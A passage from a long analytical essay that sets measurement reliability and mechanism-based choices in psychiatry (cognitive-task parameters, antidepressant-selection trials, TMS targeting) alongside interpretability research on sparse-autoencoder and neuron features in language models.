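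The links to symptoms were weaker still. People with more anxiety and low mood were slightly less sensitive to reward in the effort task (r = −0.10, which accounts for 1% of the variation between people), but the same prediction narrowly failed with a standard depression questionnaire. In the dots task, people with less motivation and interest were slightly less sensitive to reward (also r = −0.10). This matches the direction of the 2013 result, but the link vanished when the researchers estimated it inside the model. The abstract names the four-door task, not the dots task, as the second one with a link to symptoms, although the planned prediction for the four-door task just missed significance.

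### How much of this is noise

Noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them. If the errors are independent, then

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose the true correlation between learning rate and anhedonia is 0.5, the task's reliability is 0.4, and the questionnaire's is 0.8. Researchers should then expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.28. They would need about 30 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 95 for one of 0.28. A study of 40 people could easily miss a strong relationship, and many early studies were about that size or smaller.

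The formula can also estimate the true correlation from the observed one. With a reliability of 0.43 for the task and an assumed 0.8 for the questionnaire, an observed correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a true one of about 0.17, which is still only 3% of the variation. So noise explains part of the weakness of the observed correlations but probably not most of it, at least for these tasks.

Pike and colleagues suggest other reasons why a task parameter might not correlate with symptoms. Few people in a general sample have severe symptoms, and the relationship might only appear above some threshold of illness. Questionnaires cover the past weeks or a whole lifetime, whereas a task covers at most half an hour of choices. A parameter may also change between sessions because the person has changed. If a learning rate follows mood, a good measure of it should have low reliability over two weeks,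 but the changes should track mood.

Evidence had already cast doubt on the hope that a computational model would give a more reliable measure of noisy behaviour. Pike, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks*, tested 58 people twice, at least two weeks apart. In one task, participants learned to press one key for a large circle and another for a small one, earning $4 for getting one size right and $1 for the other. They then saw circles midway in size between the two. People who are anxious or depressed more often press the key for the smaller reward. In the other task, participants learned when to press a key and when to hold back, either to win points or to avoid losing them.

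Simple scores, such as the share of medium circles treated as high-paying, had reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.49. Many of the computational models' parameters were less reliable. Fitting both sessions together made some parameters more reliable, but not all. The researchers also used each person's parameters from one session to predict that person's choices in the other. The predictions were better than chance, but in three of four comparisons they were not significantly better than predictions from the average participant's parameters.

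With only 58 people, these estimates are imprecise. In the larger 2026 study, the models did better, with parameters about as reliable as simple scores, but that still isn't the gain modellers had hoped for. Unreliable measures can mean that a trial needs many more participants. By the 2024 study's estimate, detecting a drug's small effect on one of these scores takes roughly four times as many participants at a reliability of 0.48 as at 0.9.

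### Training the same dictionary twice

Measurements are more repeatable in a language model than in a patient. If a researcher runs the same text through the same model and the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) twice, every feature has the same activity both times. The variation comes from training the SAE, which starts from random weights. A different random seed can produce a different dictionary of features.

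Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They concluded that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations, but that researchers should not treat its features as a complete list of those the model "truly" uses.

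The share depends on what counts as the same feature. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and count anything above 0.7 as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a lenient count, in which a feature needs only one close counterpart in the other dictionary, and a strict count, which pairs features one to one and requires both the direction that activates the feature and the direction it adds to match.

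Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They counted matches leniently, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. But few features were close to average. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. With longer training, the share of these unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

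The unstable features matter less than the stable ones. Deleting them damaged the reconstructed activations far less than deleting a quarter as many stable features. They mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

The unstable features aren't random either, since two SAEs may find the same plane within the activations but represent it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to check that this can happen. They built the data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is a test of parameter recovery, and it fails for much the same reason as with ρ and β. The data determine the plane but not the directions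 within it, just as they determine the product of ρ and β but not their separate values.

The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, or pieces of text, with a reference trained on 500 million. For one common type of SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. Yet even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference. How well an SAE reconstructs activations is a poor guide to whether someone else's SAE would contain the same features, though researchers often judge SAEs this way.

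One remedy is to use an older, more stable type of SAE. On GPT-2, 81% of its features reappeared almost every time, compared with 52% for the type that Gerasimov and colleagues mainly studied, but it explained less of the variation in the activations (83% against 89%). Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by pooling features from many SAEs, keeping those that reappeared consistently, and briefly training an SAE that started with them. Psychiatrists could likewise measure a patient's learning rate more reliably by testing the patient many times, but few patients would complete that many tests.

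### Labels on new text

A feature is a direction that someone has to interpret. Researchers usually have a language model write a description of the feature from texts on which it is active. They then test the description by asking a model to use it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. For some of the Gemma SAEs, Ghosh and colleagues report scores of roughly 0.70 to 0.74 on this test, where 1 is perfect. Using a hundred times more training data barely changed the scores.

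Such labels hold up moderately well on new text, but less well from one SAE to another. One feature in the smallest Gemma SAE was labeled as being about medical topics, particularly cancer, while its best match in the reference SAE was labeled as being about mathematical expressions, code and lists. The two features' directions were only moderately similar. Another pair, with nearly identical directions, had nearly identical labels about comparisons such as "more than". Ghosh and colleagues picked these pairs as illustrations, so it's unclear how common such mismatches are.

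A good score also doesn't prove that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and could still get high label scores. One likely reason is that even random weights pass on some information about the input word. A stability check revealed the problem, because most features of the random network did not reappear with a new seed.

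Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results with a 2009 brain-imaging demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the large number of comparisons, found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper recommends testing every explanation of a network against a specific alternative. A random network is an obvious choice and takes little effort to try.

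### Detecting a concept and producing it

In psychiatry, a parameter is useful only if it is related to symptoms. For a feature in a language model, the corresponding question is whether it affects what the model writes. The equations of a sparse autoencoder don't settle this, because the direction that activates a feature need not match the direction the feature adds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a feature as alive if the cosine similarity between these two directions is above 0.1, which allows them to be almost at right angles. Later layers may then use the added direction in a way that is hard to predict from the texts that activate the feature.

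A neuron is one of the model's own units, so it can be studied without an SAE. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Someone looking for a way to make the model say "John" would overlook it, and someone who steered with it based on that description would get a puzzling result and might wrongly blame the neuron.

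It is safer to examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap used both criteria to choose neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Reproducibility may matter less for controlling a model than for explaining it. In several tests, Ghosh and colleagues suppressed or altered features to change one attribute of the model's answers and leave others alone. SAEs trained on little data sometimes did as well as the reference SAE, or better, even though few of their features had a strict match in it. A feature can therefore be useful for control even if no other SAE contains it.

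### Neurons or features

Neurons have an advantage as units of measurement because they are part of the model. Two laboratories studying the same model measure the same neurons, regardless of any random seed they choose. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

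Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks it was misread. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most odd combinations of texts that a neuron responds to arise because the neuron learns to detect new, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final list of texts would think the combination was arbitrary.

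Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure, but it used weaker tools and studied a much older model. The new figures are preliminary, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on how one job is defined.

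A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer evidence. In it, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, so a vague label such as "sport" would be enough to pick out most texts about baseball. In a harder test, the agents wrote new passages from the descriptions, and these activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

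Part of the dispute is about whether to count a neuron's jobs by the texts that activate it or by what it adds. The "John" neuron has two unrelated jobs by the first method but only one by the second. Shone and Dunlap used the second method and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the old observation that neurons are active on many unrelated texts. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. By comparison, learning rates carried over much less well between tasks.

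SAEs were also favored because they were believed to break a computation into fewer pieces than neurons do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons do this just as well. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than directions computed from the activations as a whole. Cammarata also found another early image model hard to interpret and attributes this to its architecture, so the AlexNet result may not apply to modern language models.

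Even if most neurons are readable, a developer may have to read very many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally had to do with that fact. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in their model with only a 2.9% rise in its prediction error, but this was only one model, and it was of a kind that uses only part of its network for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest. The number needed still rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons.

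## Choosing a patient's treatment by mechanism or by prediction

Doctors still find the right antidepressant for a patient largely by trial and error. As many as half of patients don't respond to the first drug, and improvement often takes four to six weeks to show, according to *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* (Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues, 2021). A patient given the wrong drug first can easily lose a month or two. Even a measurement as noisy as a learning rate from a single session, or an algorithm with no model of mechanism, would be worth using if it improved the first choice on average.

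Researchers have now tested both ways of choosing a treatment, by mechanism and by prediction, in randomised trials. The results so far favour the prediction algorithms, but by less than the headlines suggest, and nobody has yet compared the two approaches directly.

### Prognostic and prescriptive markers

A prognostic marker predicts a patient's outcome whatever the treatment, while a prescriptive marker predicts which treatment will work better for that patient. Suppose doctors can give drug A or drug B, and a test divides patients into two equal groups, positive and negative. The table shows the share of patients who would respond to each drug if the test were purely prognostic and if it were prescriptive.

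| Test result | Prognostic: drug A | Prognostic: drug B | Prescriptive: drug A | Prescriptive: drug B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Negative | 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% |

With the prognostic test, 55% of all patients respond however the doctor distributes the drugs. With the prescriptive test, 55% also respond if the doctor assigns the drugs at random, but 70% respond if patients who test positive get drug A and those who test negative get drug B.

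Suppose a researcher assigns the drugs by coin toss, then compares positive with negative patients without regard to which drug they took. The prognostic test would look impressive, with response rates of 70% and 40%. Both groups would respond 55% of the time on the prescriptive test, so it would look worthless. How well a marker predicts who gets better therefore doesn't show how useful it is for choosing a drug.

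What matters for the choice is the difference between the drugs at each value m of the marker:

d(m) = P(response | drug A, m) − P(response | drug B, m)

A marker can change the best choice only if d is above zero for some patients and below zero for others. If positive patients respond to A 80% of the time and to B 60%, and negative patients 50% and 45%, then d depends on the marker but A is the better drug for everyone. (The marker might still matter if A had worse side effects.)

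One prognostic marker comes from EMBARC, a US trial in which several hundred people with depression took either the antidepressant sertraline or a placebo for eight weeks. *Neural Predictors of the Antidepressant Placebo Response*, a review, reports an analysis of brain-wave recordings from 248 of them. Stronger theta waves in a region near the front of the brain predicted more improvement across the drug and placebo groups combined. Another analysis found that they predicted improvement within the placebo group. This might help a doctor tell a patient what to expect, but it is not a reason to prescribe sertraline.

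Prescriptive markers are much harder to establish. Researchers have to compare the difference between two drugs in patients with the marker to the difference in patients without it, and they estimate each difference from half the sample. The standard error is twice as large as for a simple comparison of the two drugs, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. Each patient also takes only one of the drugs at a time. *Towards causal inference-based antidepressant selection with brain and blood biomarkers* (2026) reports 82% accuracy for the outcomes that patients actually had. A doctor needs to know how those patients would have done on the other drug, which the paper leaves to future prospective studies.

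The distinction also applies to language models. A developer may be able to predict from a model's activations when it will flatter its user, but can't determine from those activations whether steering or fine-tuning would reduce the flattery more.

### PReDicT: checking for an early sign

Depressed people tend to see ambiguous faces as less happy than other people do. Antidepressants of several classes start to shift this bias early in treatment, before patients notice much change in mood, and the shift is associated with later improvement. If the shift helps bring about recovery, a doctor could look for it after a week and change the treatment of patients who don't show it.

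The PReDicT test follows this reasoning. Patients saw faces showing emotions at ten levels of intensity, each for half a second, and named the emotion. They did this before their first dose and again a week later. An algorithm used the changes in their answers and in their symptoms on a questionnaire to classify each patient as responding or not responding.

PReDicT's method is partly mechanistic. Nobody would time patients' reactions to faces without the theory about emotional bias, so it passes the choice test. It does less well on the failure test, because the algorithm also used early symptoms and might have worked even if the reactions to faces added nothing to its predictions.

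Browning and colleagues randomised 913 patients in five European countries to treatment guided by the test or to usual care. If the test predicted non-response, doctors were to consider raising the dose, switching drugs or adding another. After eight weeks, 55.9% of the guided group and 51.8% of the usual-care group had responded, meaning that their depression scores had at least halved. The difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.56).

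Some other outcomes were better with the test. Anxiety fell by an extra 0.68 points on a 21-point scale, which was only just significant, and daily functioning was better at 24 weeks but not at 48. Browning and colleagues point out that a test meant to speed up recovery should produce a temporary advantage. That's reasonable, but they measured many outcomes, and doctors and patients could work out who was in which group. When trained raters assessed depression, the response rates were 57.6% with the test and 58.4% without.

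In an economic analysis of the same trial, *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment*, Perić, Mayer and colleagues (2026) found practically identical gains in quality of life over 24 weeks whether or not the test guided treatment. They estimated a 46% to 59% probability that the test was cost-effective across the five countries together, though the probability exceeded 80% in the UK. The guided group did better on a broader measure of well-being, which only British and German patients completed.

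### Why 60% accuracy achieves so little

The test predicted response with 60% accuracy in earlier work and 57.5% in the trial. About 52% of patients under usual care responded, so a doctor could have been right almost as often by predicting that everyone would respond.

Such a test can do little, as a rough calculation shows. If half of 1,000 patients would respond to their first drug, and the test is right for 60% of each half, it flags 300 of the 500 patients who won't respond and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who will.

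Doctors don't act on every flag. In the trial, they changed the medication of 65% of flagged patients in the first two weeks, compared with 20% of similar patients under usual care. The test therefore led to a change for an extra 45% of those flagged, which in this example means 135 patients who needed one and 90 who didn't. Suppose the change makes a quarter of the 135 respond by week eight and stops a tenth of the 90 from responding when they otherwise would have. The net gain is about 34 − 9 = 25 patients, or 2.5 percentage points.

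Browning and colleagues designed their trial to detect a gain of 10 points. In this example, the change would have to rescue 74% of the 135 patients to produce that gain, even if it harmed none of the 90. Detecting a gain of 2.5 points would take a trial of about 12,500 people.

Better accuracy would help, but it isn't the only thing limiting the benefit. With the same doctors and the same one-in-four chance of rescue, a perfect test would gain only 5.6 points. A warning that the current drug will fail is also of limited use without some idea of what would work better, which the test didn't provide. Most doctors who changed anything changed the dose, which may do little for common antidepressants.

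### SMART-D: matching two drugs to two sets of markers

SMART-D was an attempt to supply that idea. Zhukovsky, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *A precision medicine trial of bupropion and sertraline for major depressive disorder*, tested whether markers could show which of the two common drugs a patient should take. Sertraline raises serotonin signalling, while bupropion acts on dopamine and noradrenaline. Dopamine plays a role in learning from reward, so measuring that learning might identify the patients who would benefit from bupropion.

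The bupropion marker combined three measurements. Two of them, including sensitivity to reward, came from the task with cartoon mouths that Huys and colleagues had reanalysed in 2013. The third was a brain scan that measured how closely activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, tracked activity in part of the frontal cortex. The sertraline marker also used the scan, along with severity of depression, neuroticism, performance on an attention task and whether the patient had a job. Employment, which is hard to describe as a mechanism, had the largest weight.

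Patients with higher sensitivity to reward did better on bupropion, so even this marker doesn't follow from a simple theory of repairing a fault. Someone using that theory would have given a dopamine drug to patients with a weak response to reward, the opposite group. The choice of what to measure owed something to theory, but the researchers took the direction of the effect from the EMBARC data.

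EMBARC was also poorly suited to finding a prescriptive marker, because it did not randomly assign patients to sertraline or bupropion. As *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, a position paper, explains, patients received bupropion only after sertraline had failed. Zhukovsky and colleagues trained the bupropion model on just 36 such patients. A model trained this way can predict who gets better while taking bupropion, but not who gets better because they took bupropion rather than sertraline.

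In the new trial, the researchers determined both markers for each patient, then randomly assigned a drug that was either consistent or inconsistent with them. Neither the patients nor their psychiatrists knew which. The response rates after eight weeks attracted attention. They were 71.4% for patients with both markers positive, 65.4% for those with one, and 42.9% for those with neither.

Zhukovsky and colleagues call this a 66.8% boost in response rate from using markers to guide treatment. But the percentage compares two kinds of patient, regardless of which drug they took, so it doesn't measure the benefit of using markers to choose a drug. A prognostic marker would produce the same pattern. The groups are also tiny, with 10 of 14 patients responding in one and 3 of 7 in the other. If the markers predicted nothing, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 35% of the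 time (Fisher's exact test). One more responder among the seven would have raised their rate from 43% to 57%.

The evidence that the markers predicted how quickly patients improved is slightly better. Symptoms fell faster over the eight weeks in patients with at least one positive marker, and the overall difference between the three groups was significant (p = 0.029). This also held regardless of the drug.

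The planned test of matching found no benefit. Of the patients who took a drug consistent with their markers, 61.5% responded, compared with 66.7% of those who took an inconsistent one. The detailed results are less favorable to matching than these totals suggest. Patients with two positive markers always counted as matched, and those with none always counted as unmatched because no drug suited their markers. Excluding these two groups leaves the patients for whom the choice of drug could matter.

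| Positive markers | Responded on a matched drug | Responded on an unmatched drug |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 of 14 | (not possible) |
| One | 6 of 12 | 11 of 14 |
| Neither | (not possible) | 3 of 7 |
| Total | 16 of 26 | 14 of 21 |

If the markers are prognostic, the comparison of totals favoured the matched group, because it contained all the patients with the best outlook and none with the worst. Even so, the matched group did no better overall. Among patients with exactly one positive marker, those who took the drug that didn't match it responded more often (79% against 50%). With so few patients, this difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.22), and it would be foolish to prescribe against the markers because of it.

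SMART-D was too small to detect a useful but moderate benefit from matching, so it doesn't show that matching can't work. With 26 patients in one group and 21 in the other, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, such as 87% against 50%. The researchers also give a reason to expect little difference between these drugs. Both act on the same family of brain chemicals, and they work about equally well on average. If both relieve depression in the same way, there may be no prescriptive marker to find.

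Reports for the public were less careful. *A new era of precision depression treatment*, a news item from UC Irvine, the senior researcher's university, opens with the gain of nearly 67 percent and mentions the failure of matching much further down. *Predictive Biomarkers Tested in Clinical Trial Corresponded With 66% Improvement* (2026), from the research charity BBRF, gives a total of 47 patients, but its subgroups add up to 48. According to the research paper, the numbers differ because 48 people had a marker result, but one, who had a single positive marker, dropped out before the first follow-up.

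Doctors might eventually use markers like these to identify patients who are positive for neither and start them sooner on a different kind of treatment, such as ketamine or brain stimulation. This would help only if those patients do better on such treatments than on ordinary antidepressants. SMART-D did not test that claim, which is also prescriptive.

### PETRUSHKA: prediction plus preference

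The most successful large trial so far tested PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool that gives doctor and patient a shortlist of three antidepressants. The trial used no brain scans, cognitive tasks or model of mechanism. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues built the tool from 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants and the health records of 187,757 patients in England who took fluoxetine (*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, 2025).

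For a patient p and a drug X, the tool predicts the severity of depression after eight weeks as

ŷ(X, p) = ŷ(fluoxetine, p) + Δ(X, p)

The first term comes from the health records and is prognostic. It varies between patients but is the same for every drug, so it can't affect their ranking. Only Δ, the estimated difference between drug X and fluoxetine for a patient with these characteristics, can favour one drug over another. Most of the patients in the dataset therefore helped to predict how well someone would do, while the trials provided the information about which drug to prescribe.

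The tool relies less on individual differences when it predicts side effects and the chance of stopping a drug. It starts from a patient's risk on a reference drug and applies an average odds ratio for each alternative. If mirtazapine causes more weight gain than sertraline on average, the tool predicts a higher risk on mirtazapine for every patient, and only the size of the risk differs between patients.

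Efficacy, the chance of stopping treatment and side effects each count for a third of a drug's score. The tool divides the side-effect third according to which side effects the patient most wants to avoid. Suppose two drugs are equal on efficacy and the chance of stopping. On a scale where 1 is best, drug A scores 0.3 for avoiding weight gain and 0.9 for avoiding sexual problems, and drug B has the reverse. A patient who cares only about avoiding weight gain should get B, and one who cares only about avoiding sexual problems should get A, though both may have the same illness and the same predicted response. The patient's preference serves here as a prescriptive marker that a doctor can find out by asking.

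In a trial published in JAMA in March 2026, Andrea Cipriani of the University of Oxford and colleagues randomised 540 people with depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the PETRUSHKA tool or usual care. By eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking the drug they were first prescribed, against 27% under usual care (relative risk 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). Fewer people in the PETRUSHKA group stopped because of side effects (9% against 16%).

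Symptoms did not differ at eight weeks between patients treated with and without the prediction tool, but by 24 weeks the average depression score was 7.1 out of 27 with the tool and 9.2 without it. The University of Oxford (2026) announced that this was the first time anyone had shown a prediction tool in mental health to be effective.

Much of the data behind the 24-week benefit is missing, because only 129 people in each group, about half of those randomised, provided a depression score at that point. If people who were doing badly dropped out more often from one group than the other, the comparison could overstate or understate the benefit.

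Patients also knew that they were using a tool to personalise their treatment, which matters a great deal because the main outcome was whether they decided to keep taking the pills. Gratzer (2026), a newsletter on psychiatric research, quotes the investigators as saying they did not blind the trial because a placebo tool would have made random recommendations, which could have harmed people.

Asking patients what they want may help even if the drug they receive is no better for them. In the HCPLive interview *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani acknowledged that the trial could not separate the effect of better matching from that of shared decision-making. Separating them would take something like a factorial trial, in which some patients discuss their preferences, some receive the tool's ranking, some get both and some get neither.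 Cipriani's team is designing a double-blind study to address the question.

The tool may also have worked by changing which drugs were prescribed most often overall. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that the tool most often led to mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, whereas doctors without it mostly chose sertraline, citalopram or fluoxetine. If most people tolerate the first three better, a rule such as "start everyone on escitalopram" might have achieved much of the gain without personalisation. The trial had no group that followed such a rule.

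Psychiatric Times also reports that the benefit appeared in primary care, where 16% of patients stopped their drug with the tool and 28% without it, but not among psychiatrists' patients. The investigators, and Gregory Simon in an accompanying editorial, thought the tool would probably be less useful to specialists. They may be right, but the primary care figures imply that psychiatrists treated only 33 of the patients. Of these, 5 of 15 stopped with the tool and 3 of 18 without it, which is too few to show whether the tool helps psychiatrists' patients.

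### Smaller and messier successes

The claim that PETRUSHKA came first is disputable. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial of software that estimates a patient's chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations. Its neural network was trained only on clinical and demographic data from 9,042 patients in earlier studies. Doctors in the comparison group received the same patient questionnaires and training in treatment guidelines, which made the comparison stricter than one with usual care.

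At the end of the study, 12 of the 42 patients in the software group were in remission, compared with none of the 19 in the comparison group (p = 0.01). The trial had stopped early because it ran out of money, and the result depends heavily on the lack of remissions in the comparison group. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of such patients to reach remission anyway. If 2 of the 19 had, p would have been about 0.19. The main test also treated patients as independent, although the researchers had randomised doctors, and patients of the same doctor tend to have similar care.

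It's unclear what the predictions contributed. The software also tracked symptoms and guided doctors through the guidelines at every visit, while doctors rarely looked at the predictions after the first visit. The network usually ranked escitalopram highest, so, as with PETRUSHKA, it would have been useful to compare the software with a fixed recommendation to start with escitalopram. Several of the investigators, including Benrimoh, were affiliated with the company behind the software, and they call for independent replication.

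A 2022 trial by Jaime Delgadillo and colleagues used prediction to choose talking therapy for patients in England. An algorithm identified patients with more complex problems, who went straight to intensive therapy. The comparison group mostly began with guided self-help and moved up if it failed. About 52% of patients improved substantially with the algorithm and 45% without it. But more patients in the algorithm group had intensive therapy, so part of the gain may have come from giving more treatment rather than from giving it to the right people.

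### What separates the winners from the losers

Simon's editorial, "Picking antidepressants—patient preferences beat biomarkers", argues that choosing by expected benefits and side effects will probably help patients sooner than choosing by presumed mechanism, because psychiatrists know little about subtypes of depression or how antidepressants work. The title makes a stronger claim than this, but no patient in the PETRUSHKA trial had treatment chosen by biomarker, so the trial can't show that prediction works better than mechanism.

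The trials support that as practical advice, but they are much weaker evidence about the value of mechanisms, partly because they measured different things. Neither trial found a benefit for depressive symptoms at eight weeks. That was PReDicT's primary outcome, but PETRUSHKA's was whether patients kept taking the drug. This was a sensible choice for a tool that takes account of side effects, and it was also an outcome the tool was more likely to improve. At 24 weeks, there was a clear gap in symptoms between the groups in PETRUSHKA and almost none in PReDicT, though both trials had lost a large share of their patients by then.

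The amount of data differed even more. PETRUSHKA's relative effects came from about 40,000 trial participants, while SMART-D's bupropion marker came from 36. This advantage of prediction is likely to last because questionnaires cost less than brain scans, but it is only an advantage in cost and sample size. A marker based on a correct theory should take fewer patients to find than one sought without a theory, but 36 may still be far too few.

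The two approaches also overlap. PReDicT fed a theory-driven measurement into an algorithm, and the sertraline marker in SMART-D depended more on having a job than on anything in the brain. The trials show that theory-inspired measurements, at the quality now available, have not yet improved the choice of antidepressant enough to have a detectable effect on depressive symptoms, but neither trial shows what a well-measured mechanism could do.

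Choosing among existing antidepressants may also be the task where understanding a patient's illness helps least. If the available drugs mostly act through overlapping pathways and work about equally well, even a perfect account of the illness would do little to improve the choice. That account would be more useful to someone who could act on the faulty process directly.

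## Finding a target and intervening there: brain stimulation and fact editing

Brain stimulation, unlike drugs, lets psychiatrists choose where in the brain to act. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the scalp sends magnetic pulses into the tissue beneath it. The usual target in depression is the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a large region towards the front of the brain that helps control thought and emotion. Most clinics find it by measuring the scalp, so their patients all get the pulses in about the same place, even though the region's connections vary from person to person.

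If depression depends on a particular circuit, and a scan shows where doctors can best reach that circuit in one patient, then stimulating that spot should work better than stimulating the standard one. Researchers can test the same idea in language models, because they have methods for finding where a model stores a fact and separate methods for changing that fact. In both fields, locating the target has helped less than most people expected, though there are interesting exceptions.

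### A personal target against a standard one

The largest test in psychiatry is the BRIGhTMIND trial, which Morriss, Briley and colleagues (2024) reported in *Connectivity-guided intermittent theta burst versus repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*. It included 255 patients at five centres in England. All had tried at least two treatments without improving, and their current episode had lasted a median of six years.

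Earlier research had linked depression to a disturbed loop between the left prefrontal target and the right anterior insula, a deeper region that helps to pick out what deserves attention. For half the patients, Morriss and colleagues used a functional brain scan to find and stimulate the prefrontal spot that the insula seemed to influence most. The other half received stimulation at the standard site, F3. All patients were due to have 20 sessions over four to six weeks. The researchers hoped that the personal target would make the benefit last longer, so they followed patients for 26 weeks.

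Depression scores on the Hamilton scale fell by about eight points in both groups by week 8 and stayed down. Over the whole follow-up, adjusted scores were 0.31 points lower with the personalised target (95% confidence interval 1.87 lower to 1.24 higher). The researchers considered differences under three points too small to matter to patients, so the interval rules out a worthwhile advantage for the personalised treatment as they delivered it. At 26 weeks, 34.6% of the personalised group and 30.4% of the standard group had responded.

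Bad aim doesn't explain the result. The median distance between the intended and the actual point of stimulation was about half a centimetre.

The two groups differed in the pattern and strength of stimulation as well as its location. The standard group received ordinary repetitive pulses at 120% of motor threshold (the strength that just makes a muscle twitch), while the personalised group received rapid bursts at 80%. If the weaker bursts reduced patients' improvement by two points and the better location increased it by two, the trial would have found no difference. Both groups also had a structural scan to guide the coil, so the control treatment was more precise than what most clinics offer. We therefore can't tell from BRIGhTMIND what a functional scan would add in a clinic that positions the coil only by measuring the scalp.

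Morriss and colleagues admit that the difference in strength may have favoured the standard treatment somewhat. But they think the most likely explanation is that precise targeting of this loop doesn't matter, perhaps because stimulation at different spots spreads into the same circuits. In *Neuromodulation for treatment-resistant depression*, Idlett-Ali, Salazar and colleagues (2023) make a similar but broader proposal, that stimulation from outside the skull and stimulation from electrodes deep in the brain probably affect the same networks.

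Patients improved more if their scans before treatment showed the insula having less net influence on the prefrontal region (p = 0.046). This link was weak and equally true in both groups, so it was a prognostic marker, meaning it helped predict who would improve, but it gave no reason to prefer either site. The researchers' main predictor, which they had named in advance and used to choose the personal targets, did not predict improvement.

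### Dose or location

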